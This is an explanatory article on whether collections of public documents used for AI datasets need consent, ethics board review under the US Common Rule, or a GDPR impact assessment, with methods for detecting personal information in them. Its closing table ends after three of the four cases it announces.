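# When public, non-personal text for AI datasets needs no consent, ethics review or data-protection assessment

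## What has to be decided, and who decides it

Many datasets for training and testing AI models consist of documents that somebody else wrote and published: statutes, company policies, technical standards, government reports. A team that releases such a dataset usually adds a short statement on ethics. Often it amounts to a sentence or two, to the effect that the text was public and not about people, so that the team needed no consent, no ethics review and no data protection impact assessment. (A data protection impact assessment, or DPIA, is a written assessment that European law requires before anyone processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk.)

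A team that wants to collect several thousand statutes, company privacy policies and technical reports and publish them for model training needs to know whether it must get anyone's consent, whether an ethics board must review the work, and whether it must carry out a data-protection impact assessment (DPIA). These questions fall under different bodies of rules, and different people have the authority to answer them. The fact that the text is public largely answers the question about ethics review, at least in the United States, but is much less help in deciding whether a DPIA is needed.

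*The EMN Country Factsheets Structured Dataset* (2026) describes a collection of official factsheets on migration policy in 35 countries, and states that the collection holds no personally identifiable information because it derives exclusively from public institutional reports. That may well be true of these factsheets, but the reason does not establish it, since public reports often name people. *Visibility Without Guidance* (2026), a study of official crisis communication in Lebanon, was more careful. It kept only the institutions' own output, excluded all user comments and replies, and then argued that the study "would normally fall outside the scope of human-subjects ethics review". This is still the researchers' own prediction of what a review board would find.

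### Where the three questions come from

All three questions appear in the datasheet, a structured document that accompanies a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics and recommended uses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still advises against admitting any training dataset to a registry without a datasheet.

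The template's questions follow a dataset from the motive for creating it to its maintenance. Those on consent, ethics review and impact assessment come under "collection process". An earlier draft had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, but Gebru and colleagues removed it because product teams were more likely to answer such questions when they met them at the relevant stage of the work.

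Dataset creators first state whether any ethical review took place, for instance by an institutional review board, and what the outcome was. If the dataset does not relate to people, they may then skip the remaining questions in that part, an instruction that has shaped many short ethics statements. Those questions cover whether the individuals concerned were notified, whether they consented, whether they could later withdraw consent, and whether anyone analysed the dataset's potential impact on data subjects, meaning the people to whom personal data relate. A team with a collection of statutes can therefore skip the questions about consent and impact assessment, but it must still state whether an ethics review took place.

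Gebru and colleagues recommend reading the condition for the skip broadly, so that "any dataset containing text that was written by people relates to people". Taken literally, this rules out the skip for almost every collection of documents, because people wrote the statutes and privacy policies too. The team would then have to answer every question, even if only to record that it asked nobody for consent and why. In the January 2020 version of their template, the skip instruction was a question ("Does the dataset relate to people?") without this advice beside it, and Microsoft's fill-in form has the same question. A team that works from the question alone can answer "no" in good faith.

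Neither answer settles the legal question, so the team also has to consult the rules on research ethics and data protection. After lawyers reviewed the template, Gebru and colleagues removed questions explicitly about regulatory compliance and added factual ones that creators could answer without making legal judgements. Their sense of "relates to people" is also much broader than the legal tests. For example, a statute has human authors, but its text may contain no information about any of them.

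### Who has the authority to answer

An ethics board is a committee that reviews research involving people. In the United States it is called an institutional review board (IRB), and elsewhere usually a research ethics board or committee. The main US regulation is the Common Rule, 45 CFR 46, which covers research that participating federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board has at least five members. One must come from a scientific field, one from outside science, and one must have no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a project, require changes or reject it. It considers whether the risks to the people studied are reasonable given the expected benefits, and how the researchers will handle consent and privacy.

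An ethics board reviews only research on human subjects, so it has nothing to review in a project without them. A human subject is, roughly, a living person about whom a researcher either obtains data by interacting with them or obtains or generates identifiable private information.

But somebody has to establish that there are none, or that the work qualifies for an exemption. According to HHS guidance, the regulations do not specify who at an institution decides on exemptions, or require that anyone besides the investigator be involved. The department's Office for Human Research Protections still recommends that investigators not decide alone, because they have an interest in the outcome. It accepts lighter arrangements, such as a yes-or-no checklist that the researcher files with the institution before starting. Universities have set their own rules. At Marshall University, the board chairs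 and the director of the research integrity office determine whether a study counts as human subjects research. The University of Virginia tells its investigators that they cannot "self-exempt".

Funders and publishers also have a say. The head of a federal agency makes the final judgement on whether the Common Rule covers a particular activity. Journals and conferences have no such legal role, but they can refuse a paper. WCG, a commercial review board, advises researchers that many publications require some form of board determination before they will publish results, though WCG offers these determinations and so has an interest in saying this. A team that intends to publish would do well to read the venue's rules before collecting anything, while a board can still review the plan.

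The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data, which are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Processing covers almost anything one can do with data, including collecting, storing and publishing them. The person or body that decides why and how the data are processed, called the controller, makes the decisions that the law requires, without a counterpart to the board. The controller works out whether the law applies, chooses a legal ground, judges whether a data-protection impact assessment (DPIA) is necessary, and is accountable for all of it afterwards.

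Who the controller is depends on the facts, and dataset projects often split the work. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body that issues guidance on the GDPR, covered the usual arrangements in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026). Under the draft, a developer that hires a firm to gather pages according to its documented instructions will generally be the controller, and the firm may be only a processor acting on its behalf. If the developer instead uses a dataset that another organisation has already scraped, each is in principle responsible for its own processing. Two organisations that decide the purpose and the collection criteria together are jointly responsible. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026. The guidelines address private bodies only, so a university team can use their reasoning but cannot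 rely on them as guidance for its own case.

US research ethics and the GDPR treat consent differently. In US research ethics, consent arises once a project has human subjects and no exemption, and the board then ensures that the researchers obtain it or qualify for a waiver. Under the GDPR, consent is one of six possible legal grounds for processing personal data, and the controller chooses among them. The EDPB thinks consent will most probably not work for scraping, because the organisation has no direct relationship with the people whose data it collects and could hardly reach them all beforehand. Private developers mostly rely on legitimate interest, which permits processing without consent if the processing is necessary for that interest and the interests of the people concerned do not override it.

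### Three meanings of "unnecessary"

When a team writes that a review or an assessment was unnecessary, it may mean any of three things, and its duties are very different in each case.

Text may need no ethics review or data-protection impact assessment (DPIA) because the rules do not apply to it. A statute that names nobody involves no human subject and contains no personal data, so there is nothing for a board to review or a DPIA to assess. US institutions record the ethics determination as "not human subjects research". The team then has nothing further to do under either set of rules, provided the documents are what it thinks they are.

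It may also mean that the rules apply but exempt the work. Under the Common Rule, secondary research on identifiable private information is exempt if that information is publicly available. The people concerned are still human subjects, and a change of plan can take the study outside the terms of the exemption. SACHRP, the federal advisory committee on human research protections, observed in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) that AI research on data collected for another purpose, such as medical records or social media posts, often falls into this category. An exemption can also cover only part of a project. *GovScape* (2025), which describes a search system for 70 million pages of US government PDFs, reports an exemption from the University of Washington for its analysis of usage logs. That exemption applies to research on what users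 did and does not determine whether using the PDFs requires review.

The rules may also apply in full when the risk is too low to require a formal assessment. This is the most common reason a DPIA isn't needed, so not needing one is no evidence that the GDPR didn't apply. For example, a controller that publishes a few hundred technical reports with their authors' names on them is processing personal data. It may reasonably conclude that high risk is unlikely and that it can do without a DPIA. It must still have a legal ground, tell people about the processing or have a valid reason for not doing so, and collect no more personal data than it needs.

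Consent does not fit this scheme well. A controller that relies on legitimate interest needs no consent, but it must meet the conditions for that legal basis, so it is neither outside the law nor exempt from it.

Statements in published papers often confuse these meanings or give only half of the test. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), a study of online shops' privacy policies, states that the researchers did not interact with human subjects and "therefore" needed no IRB approval. That reason is insufficient under the Common Rule, because research can involve human subjects without any interaction if it uses identifiable private information. A few sentences later, the paper adds that the policies are public informational documents with no private data in them, and the two reasons together justify its conclusion.

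### Private information and personal data

Much of the confusion comes from "private" and "personal", which everyday English treats as near synonyms. Under the Common Rule, information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it will not become public. Under the GDPR, data are personal if they relate to someone identifiable. Publishing information can therefore end its privacy under the Common Rule, but information about an identifiable person, including their name, is still personal data under the GDPR after publication.

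The two distinctions cut across each other, so that a document can fall into any of four positions:

| | Personal | Non-personal |
|---|---|---|
| **Private** | A patient's medical record | Treatment notes from which nobody can realistically trace the patient |
| **Public** | A technical report with its author's name on the cover | A statute that names no one |

For the medical record and the statute, the US and European rules lead to the same result. The treatment notes are harder to classify, because whether they are personal data can depend on who holds them. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a draft, the same excerpts can be personal data for the hospital, which can identify its patients, and anonymous for an independent research institute that has no realistic way to identify them.

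Dataset teams deal most often with technical reports. Suppose a report on corrosion in bridges includes the name and work email address of the engineer who wrote it. Under US rules, the engineer is not a human subject, because the team has neither interacted with the engineer nor obtained private information. Someone who signs a published report cannot expect their name to stay private. An ethics board therefore has no reason to review the team's work. If a board did consider some detail in the report private, the exemption for publicly available material would probably apply.

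In Europe the same name is personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided almost exactly this point in *Mgr. L. H. v Ministerstvo zdravotnictví* (2025). A man had asked the Czech health ministry who had signed its contracts for COVID-19 tests and the accompanying certificates. The ministry released the certificates but blacked out the names, signatures and positions of the people who had signed for the companies. The Court of Justice held that the first name, surname and signature of a person acting for a company are personal data, even if the person supplied them in the course of professional work. The Czech court that referred the case had been inclined to treat such details as information about the companies, which the GDPR does not protect, but the Court of Justice held that this exclusion covers a company's own name and contact details.

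This rests on a distinction between two rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The EDPS (2015), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, argued in a pleading before the same court that whether an activity is professional or private might matter to the right to privacy in Article 7. It argued that the distinction was irrelevant to the right to data protection in Article 8, which also covers professional data. The Common Rule has no equivalent of the right to data protection, but it does not affect foreign laws, so a US board's finding does not relieve a team of its obligations under the GDPR.

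The EU's proposed Digital Omnibus would have made whether data count as personal depend more on who holds them. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the compromise text before the Council in May 2026 dropped that change. The change would have made little difference to the bridge report, because the name on its cover identifies the author to every reader.

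The team may still be able to keep the name and publish the report, but it needs a better reason for keeping the name than that it was already public. For *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025), the researchers downloaded a million official decisions and left the personal names in, reasoning that the records are publicly available. A US ethics board would probably accept that, but it doesn't settle the controller's main question under the GDPR, which is what legal basis it has for processing the names. *A curated global dataset of open science initiatives and policies* (2026) reports that no data were collected from human research participants, and separately warns that its open licence does not override data-protection duties where publicly listed professional contacts are identifiable.

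## Checking whether the documents contain information about people

A team with several thousand documents will not read them all, so its statement that they contain nothing about people is an estimate. The answers on ethics review and data protection depend on the accuracy of that estimate. A sound way to make the estimate is to list the documents by type, work out where people could appear in each type (such as a name on the cover of a technical report), search the text automatically, and then read a random sample by hand.

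The EDPB's draft on scraping includes a data inventory among the steps a controller should take before collecting anything. In its draft on anonymisation, the EDPB recommends mapping the data early because this can immediately show that a dataset is not anonymous. If the dataset contains a name, an email address or a phone number, no further technical analysis is necessary.

### Listing the documents and where people appear in them

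The inventory needs a row for each source and type of document, with the number of documents and their dates, languages and file formats. Dates matter because the GDPR protects only living people. Language and format matter because automatic detectors do worse in some languages and cannot process scanned pages until other software converts them to text.

For each type, someone then opens a few examples and notes where people appear:

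| Type of document | Usual places | Easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes | Signatures of ministers or heads of state | Acts that concern one named individual |
| Company privacy policies | Contact details of a data protection officer | The owner's name and home address, if the business is one person |
| Technical standards | Editors and committee members | Contributors named in annexes and revision histories |
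| Technical and government reports | Bylines, acknowledgements, contact details | Quoted interviewees, case studies, photographs and their captions |

A reference list with fifty entries may contain more than a hundred names, few of which appear in the places listed in the table. These names also identify people, so the team should record them, but in a separate category. Otherwise a name search will flag almost every report, and rarer finds, such as a quoted patient, will be hard to spot among the citations.

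It also helps to record whether each detail found about a person is a name in a professional role, a contact detail, or something about their private life. US ethics rules and European law treat these differently, so a log that records only whether a document contains information about people is not enough for applying both.

### Searching by pattern and by name

Detectors use either patterns or trained models. A pattern, usually a regular expression, describes the format of a string, such as the characters, @ sign and domain that make up an email address. The EDPB's scraping draft recommends pattern filters for details with a recognisable format, like phone and social security numbers. Names have no fixed format, so finding them requires a model trained on labelled text to recognise words that refer to a person.

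*PIIBench* (2026), which merges existing test sets for personal-information detectors, warns that rule-based tools miss names and job titles in free text. These are often the main personal information in published documents. A team that searches the bridge corrosion report using only patterns will find the engineer's email address but miss the name above it.

Two figures describe a detector's errors. Recall is the share of real cases that it finds, and precision is the share of its finds that are real:

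recall = true finds / (true finds + misses)

precision = true finds / (true finds + false alarms)

Suppose 300 documents in a collection of 5,000 contain personal details, and a detector has 90% recall and 25% precision, counted by document. It finds 270 of the 300. Those 270 are a quarter of the documents it flags, so it flags 1,080 in total, and 810 of them are false alarms. Reviewing 1,080 documents is tedious but possible. The 30 documents it misses are a more serious problem, because someone who reviews only the flagged documents won't see them.

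Tools that detect personal details can produce many false positives. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool that combines pattern matching with name recognition, on tutoring sessions with labelled personal details. Two versions of the tool had recall of 75% and 78%, but precision of only 25% and 23%. Several large language models matched that recall with far better precision. Mathematics sessions are full of numbers that a detector can mistake for phone or account numbers, and technical standards probably cause the same problem.

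Recall also varies a good deal with the text. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, publicly downloadable detector that had 98% recall on a large synthetic benchmark but 79.5% on a synthetic set of legal questions and medical consultations. Unusual account numbers in the second set caused part of the drop, and further training on a tenth of that set's training data largely closed the gap.

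Context made a larger difference. In short English examples, overall recall was 86% when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before the detail and 58% without one. Without such a phrase, recall fell from 92% to 32% for phone numbers, but only from 99% to 89% for names. A bare list of contacts at the back of a standard resembles the examples without a phrase. On synthetic text in thirteen other languages, recall ranged from 80% in Hausa to 93% in Portuguese.

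The labels matter as much as the error rates. Privacy Filter's label for names covers only private persons, so by design it may not flag the name of a minister who signed a decree, even though that name is personal data under the GDPR. De Bourcy and colleagues list possible misuses of the filter, including treating text it leaves unredacted as safe to release.

Test sets define personal information differently, so error rates from different papers are hard to compare. *PIIBench* had to reduce more than 80 label variants to 48 in order to combine its sources. A team with the resources can label some of its own documents and measure the detector on those. *StarCoder* (2023), a paper on a language model for programming code, did this with 7,878 labelled examples to train a detector and another 4,000 to test it. The detector beat regular expressions but did not get noticeably better at finding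 usernames, so the team left usernames out of the redaction. A decision like that belongs in the dataset's documentation, since users may otherwise assume that the filter covered everything.

Published recall is usually the share of individual details found, which can mislead a team that is judging whole documents. If a detector has a 90% chance of finding each name and a document contains five, it will almost certainly flag the document, but it will find all five names only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but in practice a detector that misses an unfamiliar name on page 1 may well miss it on page 40 too. Detectors are therefore better at selecting documents for a person to check than at removing personal details without human review.

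### Reading a random sample

After the search, someone should read a random sample of the documents in full, including the front and back matter. If the reader finds no information about people in 300 documents, the team can work out how high the proportion of documents containing such information might plausibly be in the whole collection, but it cannot conclude that the proportion is zero.

If a share *p* of the collection contains personal details, one randomly chosen document is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* documents are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a completely clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

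(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 documents, the 95% upper bound is 1%, or 0.99% without the approximation.

A sample can support the claim that personal details are rare, but almost never the claim that there are none. If a reader finds no personal details in 300 randomly chosen documents, they can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the collection contains any. That could still be 50 documents in a collection of 5,000, or 10,000 in a collection of a million. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 documents with no personal details. To rule out even one remaining document in the collection of 5,000 with the same confidence, the reader would have to check 4,750 of them.

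The bound holds only if the sample is random and the reader misses nothing. A reader who notices only 90% of cases raises the bound tolerably, from 1% to about 1.1%. Choosing the first 300 files in a folder is a much worse mistake, because they may all come from one publisher. The bound applies to the collection as a whole, not to each document type. If the sample consists of 100 statutes, 100 policies and 100 reports, the bound for each type is about 3%, and a team that wants 1% for the reports alone needs to read 300 reports.

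If the reader finds one document with personal details among the 300, the upper bound rises only to about 1.6%. But the statement that the collection contains nothing about people is then false, and the team has to drop that statement or remove the material.

Sampling is most useful among the documents that the detector did not flag, because those contain its misses. In the example above, 3,920 documents were unflagged and 30 of them contained personal details. If a reader checked 300 of the unflagged documents and found three with personal details, the team would estimate about 39 misses in total and a recall of roughly 87% (270 out of 309). This estimate is rough because it rests on only three misses. There is also about a 9% chance that the reader would find none of the 30, and the team would then know only that the rate among unflagged documents is probably below 1%.

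### What audits of training corpora have found

Combining automatic search with reading also works on a far larger scale. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion web images with captions. Its creators had warned in the datasheet that it was highly likely to contain sensitive data. The researchers took a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million samples, and ran Presidio over the captions and over text extracted from the images. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions. Many of its detections were false, so the researchers used them only to choose what to inspect and counted what they had confirmed by eye.

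The researchers found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates. A keyword search for résumés produced 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not obviously fake. They could match 168 of these to a real person's online profile or to news coverage. Allowing for sampling error, they estimated that the full collection, which is a thousand times larger, contains between 136,000 and 200,000 images that could be matched in this way. The true number of résumés of real people is probably higher, because the keyword search missed some résumés and many people have no public profile.

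The audit also tested CommonPool's download script, which blurs faces by default using a detector that had about 91% recall in its creators' own comparison. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector on 100,000 random images and looked at the 1,445 in which it found a face but the first had not. People appeared in 854 of them. Scaled to the whole collection, that is 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces, though most of the faces are small.

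Rates like these are unlikely in a collection of statutes, but the same method works there. The researchers' ethics board did not consider the audit to be human subjects research, because the data came from the web.

An earlier audit of text, *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues, 2023), searched two large English collections, C4 and the Pile, with Presidio and with regular expressions. For each method, the researchers then checked 200 detections of each type from C4 by hand. Presidio's precision was 99% for email addresses, 52% for names and 2.5% for credit card numbers. None of its 200 detections of US social security numbers was correct, though the researchers thought that the corpus probably contained some real ones. They also read the 100 documents with the most detections. Thirty-one were lists of mobile phone numbers with their owners'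 names, and eight were US voter lists.

They could not measure recall, because that requires text with every personal detail already marked. They also decided against hiring outside annotators, because that would have exposed the information to more strangers. Most later audits of web text have also given a fair idea of how many detections are real, but very little idea of how much the detectors missed.

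Later work with stricter patterns flagged far fewer phone numbers in the Pile. In 2023 the regular expressions flagged 74 million, and Presidio flagged 23 million. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) flagged about 1.3 million, not counting numbers with a country code. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that only about 278,000 of those were real. Their patterns cover only US and Canadian numbers, which explains part of the difference, but a raw count of detections still means little without a hand-checked estimate of precision. Email addresses are easier to detect, and Subramani et al. estimated that the Pile contains at least 12.6 million.

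In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues searched ten corpora for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They found about 630,000 and 418,000 email addresses in the two corpora that consist of scientific papers, which are the closest available measurements for a collection of technical reports. Authors commonly print their email addresses on the first page, so a team that collects research reports should expect to find them.

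### What openly licensed corpora filter out

Several recent corpora consist only of text that is in the public domain or under an open licence, which makes them better comparisons than a general web crawl. Their filters for personal information are narrow. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) uses regular expressions to replace email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders. *The German Commons* (2025), which includes legal and political texts, also uses Presidio, and removes credit card numbers, bank account numbers and web addresses as well. Neither paper lists names among the items removed, so either filter would replace the bridge engineer's email address but leave the engineer's name. Neither paper gives an error rate for its filter.

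Court decisions and histories make little sense without names, and if a detector is right about names only half the time, half of its deletions will damage the text needlessly. These are decent reasons to leave names in, but a corpus that keeps them still contains personal data, even after filtering. *Common Corpus* (2025) defines personally identifiable information as anything that can distinguish a person or trace their identity, which includes names, and notes that laws such as the GDPR protect it.

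*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes the release of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library. The team analysed the books' languages, topics, duplicates and scanning errors, but the paper lists no step for finding personal information and leaves users to consider privacy rights. The age of the books makes this omission more defensible. About 61% of the full collection dates from 1820 to 1920, and hardly anyone named in those books can still be alive. However, the analysis could not assign a valid date to about a third of the collection, so this reasoning does not cover every volume. A team with technical reports from the past twenty years could not rely on the age of its documents in this way.

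Some projects disclose possible personal information without removing it. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), on training medical language models with web pages and PDFs, states that its sources may contain personal and health information, that all of it is already public, and that the researchers did not de-identify the raw text. This disclosure is at least more accurate than claiming that the text contains nothing personal.

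*CC-OCR V2* (2026), a test set of document images, reports a more thorough procedure. Its creators screened newly collected documents for identifiers, contact details, signatures and addresses. For documents from real-world applications, they masked the sensitive parts in both the images and the annotations. They then inspected every redacted sample by hand and withheld documents that they could not safely anonymise. However, the screening covered only personal information that was not public, so a published author's name could stay. Samples from older public datasets also kept their original release status, so they may still contain personal details that the earlier creators missed.

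### Metadata, scans and empty results

A team that searches only the text can still publish names in the files' metadata. PDF and Word files often store an author's name in their properties. Word files can also keep the names of people who commented or tracked changes, and photographs can record the camera's owner and location. In the CommonPool audit, about 102,000 images had location tags. Hong and colleagues extracted the tags again for 5,000 of them and found exact coordinates in 28.6%. About 6% of the images with exact coordinates also had a person's full name in their tags. The standard download tool saved these tags for every image.

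What the team has to clean depends on what it releases. The original PDFs contain file properties that plain text does not. It is also easy to forget the catalogue. If the team removes the bylines from its reports but publishes a spreadsheet with an author column, it has still released the names, and in a more convenient form.

Scans and PDFs cause a different problem because a detector checks only the extracted text. Extraction may miss a handwritten signature entirely, and it often puts spaces or line breaks in odd places. In de Bourcy and colleagues' tests, unusual spacing inside a personal detail reduced recall to 63%, and line breaks reduced it to 81%. Whoever reads the random sample should therefore read the original files rather than the extracted text.

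A detector may find nothing because the documents contain no personal details, but also because the files were empty, the text was in a language it handles badly, or it had no label for that kind of detail. A simple test is to insert 100 invented names and contact details into copies of the documents, in the places the inventory lists, and count how many the detector finds. If it finds all 100, the rule of three applies again, and it may still miss up to 3% of similar details. Real names are often more unusual than invented ones, so the test probably overstates how well the detector works on real documents.

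Documents found to contain information about people should be kept together, apart from the rest. Under the EDPB's anonymisation draft, if a dataset mixes personal and anonymous records, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data unless its holder treats the parts separately. Separation also makes the documents easier to deal with. For example, thirty reports with names in them are much easier to manage in their own folder than scattered among 5,000 documents.

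## Whether a United States ethics board must review the work

Once a team knows where people appear in its documents, it can check whether the Common Rule applies by asking three questions. Does the rule bind the team? Is the work research? Has the team obtained information about a living person, either by interacting with them or because the documents contain private information that identifies them? If any answer is no, the federal rule requires nothing. If every answer is yes, the work may still be exempt. For a collection of published documents, the answer about private information usually decides the outcome, and the first two questions are seldom worth a long argument.

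### Whether the rule binds the team

The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), an overview written for the US Congress, says the Common Rule governs research on human subjects that federal agencies support. A university laboratory that builds a dataset with a federal grant has to comply, while a company that builds the same dataset with its own money generally does not. A company that used a federal grant for the dataset would also have to comply, because HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy*, at 45 CFR 46.102, defines an institution as any public or private entity.

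The agencies behind the rule proposed extending it to clinical trials without federal funding, but dropped the idea in the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), which announced the current version of the rule. The Food and Drug Administration's separate regulations for studies of medical products do not apply to a collection of technical standards.

Universities can require review of research that no federal agency pays for, but that duty comes from their own policies. An institution that does non-exempt research with federal support must give the government a written assurance that it will follow the rule. Geisinger, a US health system, notes in its summary of the revised rule that these assurances now cover only research that the government conducts or supports. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) has since rewritten the assurance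 form, partly to clarify that HHS's regulations apply to non-exempt research that HHS itself conducts or supports (OHRP, *February/March Newsletter*, 2026). A researcher with no federal grant should therefore read the university's policy, which may well be stricter than the law.

### Whether the work is research

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation, including its development, testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A dataset project that meets this definition is research even if the team calls it engineering or infrastructure.

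A company that gathers technical standards for its own search tool is probably not doing research in this sense, but a team that publishes a training set with a paper on how well models perform after training on it probably is. Some people have argued that even the team's work is not research if it collects data only to train or validate an algorithm, because that produces a tool and not knowledge. In October 2022, the advisory committee SACHRP accepted that argument for an algorithm that its developers will apply only to the original dataset. If they intend to use it more widely, or on data not yet collected, SACHRP thinks the work resembles developing a diagnostic test, which also uses data from a few people to draw conclusions about many others. SACHRP would give both the same oversight.

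Nearly every published training set falls on the research side of that line, because it is published so that other people can build models for new text. SACHRP only advises the Secretary of HHS, and its opinions do not bind ethics boards. But a team that has published its dataset would gain little by arguing that the work wasn't research, because it can usually show more easily that the work has no human subjects.

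The regulation also lists four kinds of activity that do not count as research. Three are public health surveillance, criminal investigations, and intelligence or security operations. The other is "scholarly and journalistic activities", with oral history, journalism, biography, literary criticism, legal research and historical scholarship as examples.

The carve-out mentions "legal research", but it covers work on statutes or court decisions only if the activities "focus directly on the specific individuals about whom the information is collected". A biography of a living judge meets this condition because it is about that judge. A team that collects 10,000 decisions from the same court to train a model that predicts outcomes is looking for a pattern across cases, not studying any one judge or litigant, so the carve-out does not apply. It is therefore of little use to most dataset projects,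 including those that use legal or historical documents.

### Whether anyone is a human subject

As under the GDPR, only living people count, and a living person can become a human subject in two ways.

Interaction includes any communication between the researcher and the person, and dataset teams do this more often than they realise. A team that emails a company's privacy officer to ask for an older version of its policy obtains information about the company but not about the officer. If the team instead asks how the officer decides which deletion requests to refuse, and then analyses the answers, it is collecting information about the officer's conduct through interaction. Similarly, paying annotators to label contract clauses need not make them human subjects, but studying how their labels vary with their age or training probably does.

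Research can also involve human subjects without any contact with them, if the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information. Three important adjectives and verbs in this part of the definition have caused some difficulty, as has the phrase "about whom", which precedes them.

In 2022, SACHRP twice rejected an argument that a researcher might make here, that the information in reports is not really "about" the people in them because a model trained on the reports learns about language. In the first version of its advice, from July, which HHS published, SACHRP said that if research involves private identifiable information, the people concerned are human subjects. In the October version, it gave the example of a researcher who scrapes photographs of faces to characterise human faces in general. It compared this with taking blood samples to establish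 the normal range for a laboratory test, where the donors are human subjects even though the researcher has no interest in any particular donor. It concluded that the drafters had not meant anyone to ask whether identifiable information is really about the person it identifies, and that asking would complicate decisions on exemptions for no good reason.

Dataset teams therefore cannot rely on the argument that they are studying language rather than people. This is right, because a patient whose illness appears in a training set has the same interest in privacy in either case.

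Whether research on published documents needs review depends mostly on whether the information in them is private. A minister who signs a decree is identifiable, but a signature on a public law is not private information. Nor is a sole trader's home address if the trader has put it in the firm's own privacy policy. A patient's health information in a government inquiry report is private, because patients tell doctors about their health to get treatment and can reasonably expect it to go no further. Complaints that an agency posted online by mistake are also private, because the people who made them could reasonably expect the same.

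Private information must also be identifiable, meaning that the researcher knows whose it is or could readily find out. The test therefore depends on which researcher holds the information. HHS's *Coded Private Information or Biospecimens Used in Research* (2018) accepts that secondary research on coded private information involves no human subject under limited conditions.

The verb "generates" is new in the current version of the rule. According to SACHRP, the drafters recognised that a researcher can identify people by combining datasets even if no single dataset identifies them. West Virginia University likewise warns its researchers that combining public datasets may bring a project back under review. For example, an accident report may describe the injuries of an unnamed inspector at a particular plant. If the team also collects the plant's annual reports, which name its only inspector,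 it may have generated identifiable private information. A collection of thousands of documents offers many such combinations, and a detector that searches one document at a time will find none of them.

Before settling on this test, the agencies asked in 2015 for comments on replacing "identifiable private information" with "personally identifiable information", a term that other federal rules use for anything that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, such as a name. They acknowledged that this would bring more research under the rule. On its face, the new term would have covered the engineer's name on the bridge report, because it does not require the information to be private.

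About 40 comments addressed the definition. Roughly 13 supported the existing one, and about ten favoured either the broader term or the definition in US health privacy law. An academic medical centre objected that the broader term was vague and would add paperwork without much extra protection. A state health department thought the burden would be manageable, because exemptions and consent waivers would still cover a lot of research. The agencies left the definition largely unchanged, which kept the main difference between the US rule and the GDPR.

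The agencies must re-examine the meaning of "identifiable private information" within a year of the revision and at least every four years after that. They must also assess which technologies can generate such information. SACHRP called the re-examination overdue in 2022. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed identifiability as an open issue, because commentators think AI is making it easier to re-identify people. A team that relies on being unable to identify someone can probably "readily" find out more now than it could when the agencies chose that word.

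### Private information that is publicly available

If the documents do contain identifiable private information, the team can turn to the exemption at 46.104(d)(4), usually called exemption 4. It covers secondary research, meaning research on information that somebody collected for another purpose. In the Social Security Administration's copy of the rule, such research needs to meet only one of several conditions. Two of them matter here:

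- The information is publicly available.
- The researcher records it so that nobody can readily work out whose it is, does not contact the people concerned, and does not re-identify them.

The first condition seems contradictory, because it is hard to see how private information could be publicly available. SACHRP acknowledged in its July 2022 advice that the regulation is ambiguous on this point.

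The most sensible reading is that the two terms describe different things. "Private" concerns what the person could expect when they gave the information or did the thing described, and "publicly available" concerns who can get the information now. Publicly available information is usually not private, but the exemption applies when it is, as with the patient in the published inquiry report.

*FAQs from Applicants*, an older, archived page for people applying to the National Institutes of Health, fits this reading. It takes "publicly available" to refer to public sources of data, such as the census. People answer a census for a specific purpose, and the statistics office later releases data from it. The page adds that human cells are not generally considered publicly available merely because a supplier makes them broadly accessible to researchers, since the public usually cannot get them.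 By the same logic, reports that an archive shows only to approved researchers would not qualify.

The second condition helps with restricted documents like these. A team may read a report that names a complainant, provided that what it records does not identify that person. But the condition is hard to meet when releasing a dataset of original documents, because copying a report with the name still in it records the name. The team would have to remove the name, and any other details that identify the person, when it makes the copy.

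The table applies the definition and the exemption to four things a team might find, assuming the people are alive and the team has not contacted them.

| What the team finds | Private? | Identifiable? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer's name on a published report | No | Yes | Not human subjects research |
| An unnamed patient whom the team could not readily identify | Yes | No | Not human subjects research |
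| A named patient in a published inquiry report | Yes | Yes | Exempt, because the report is publicly available |
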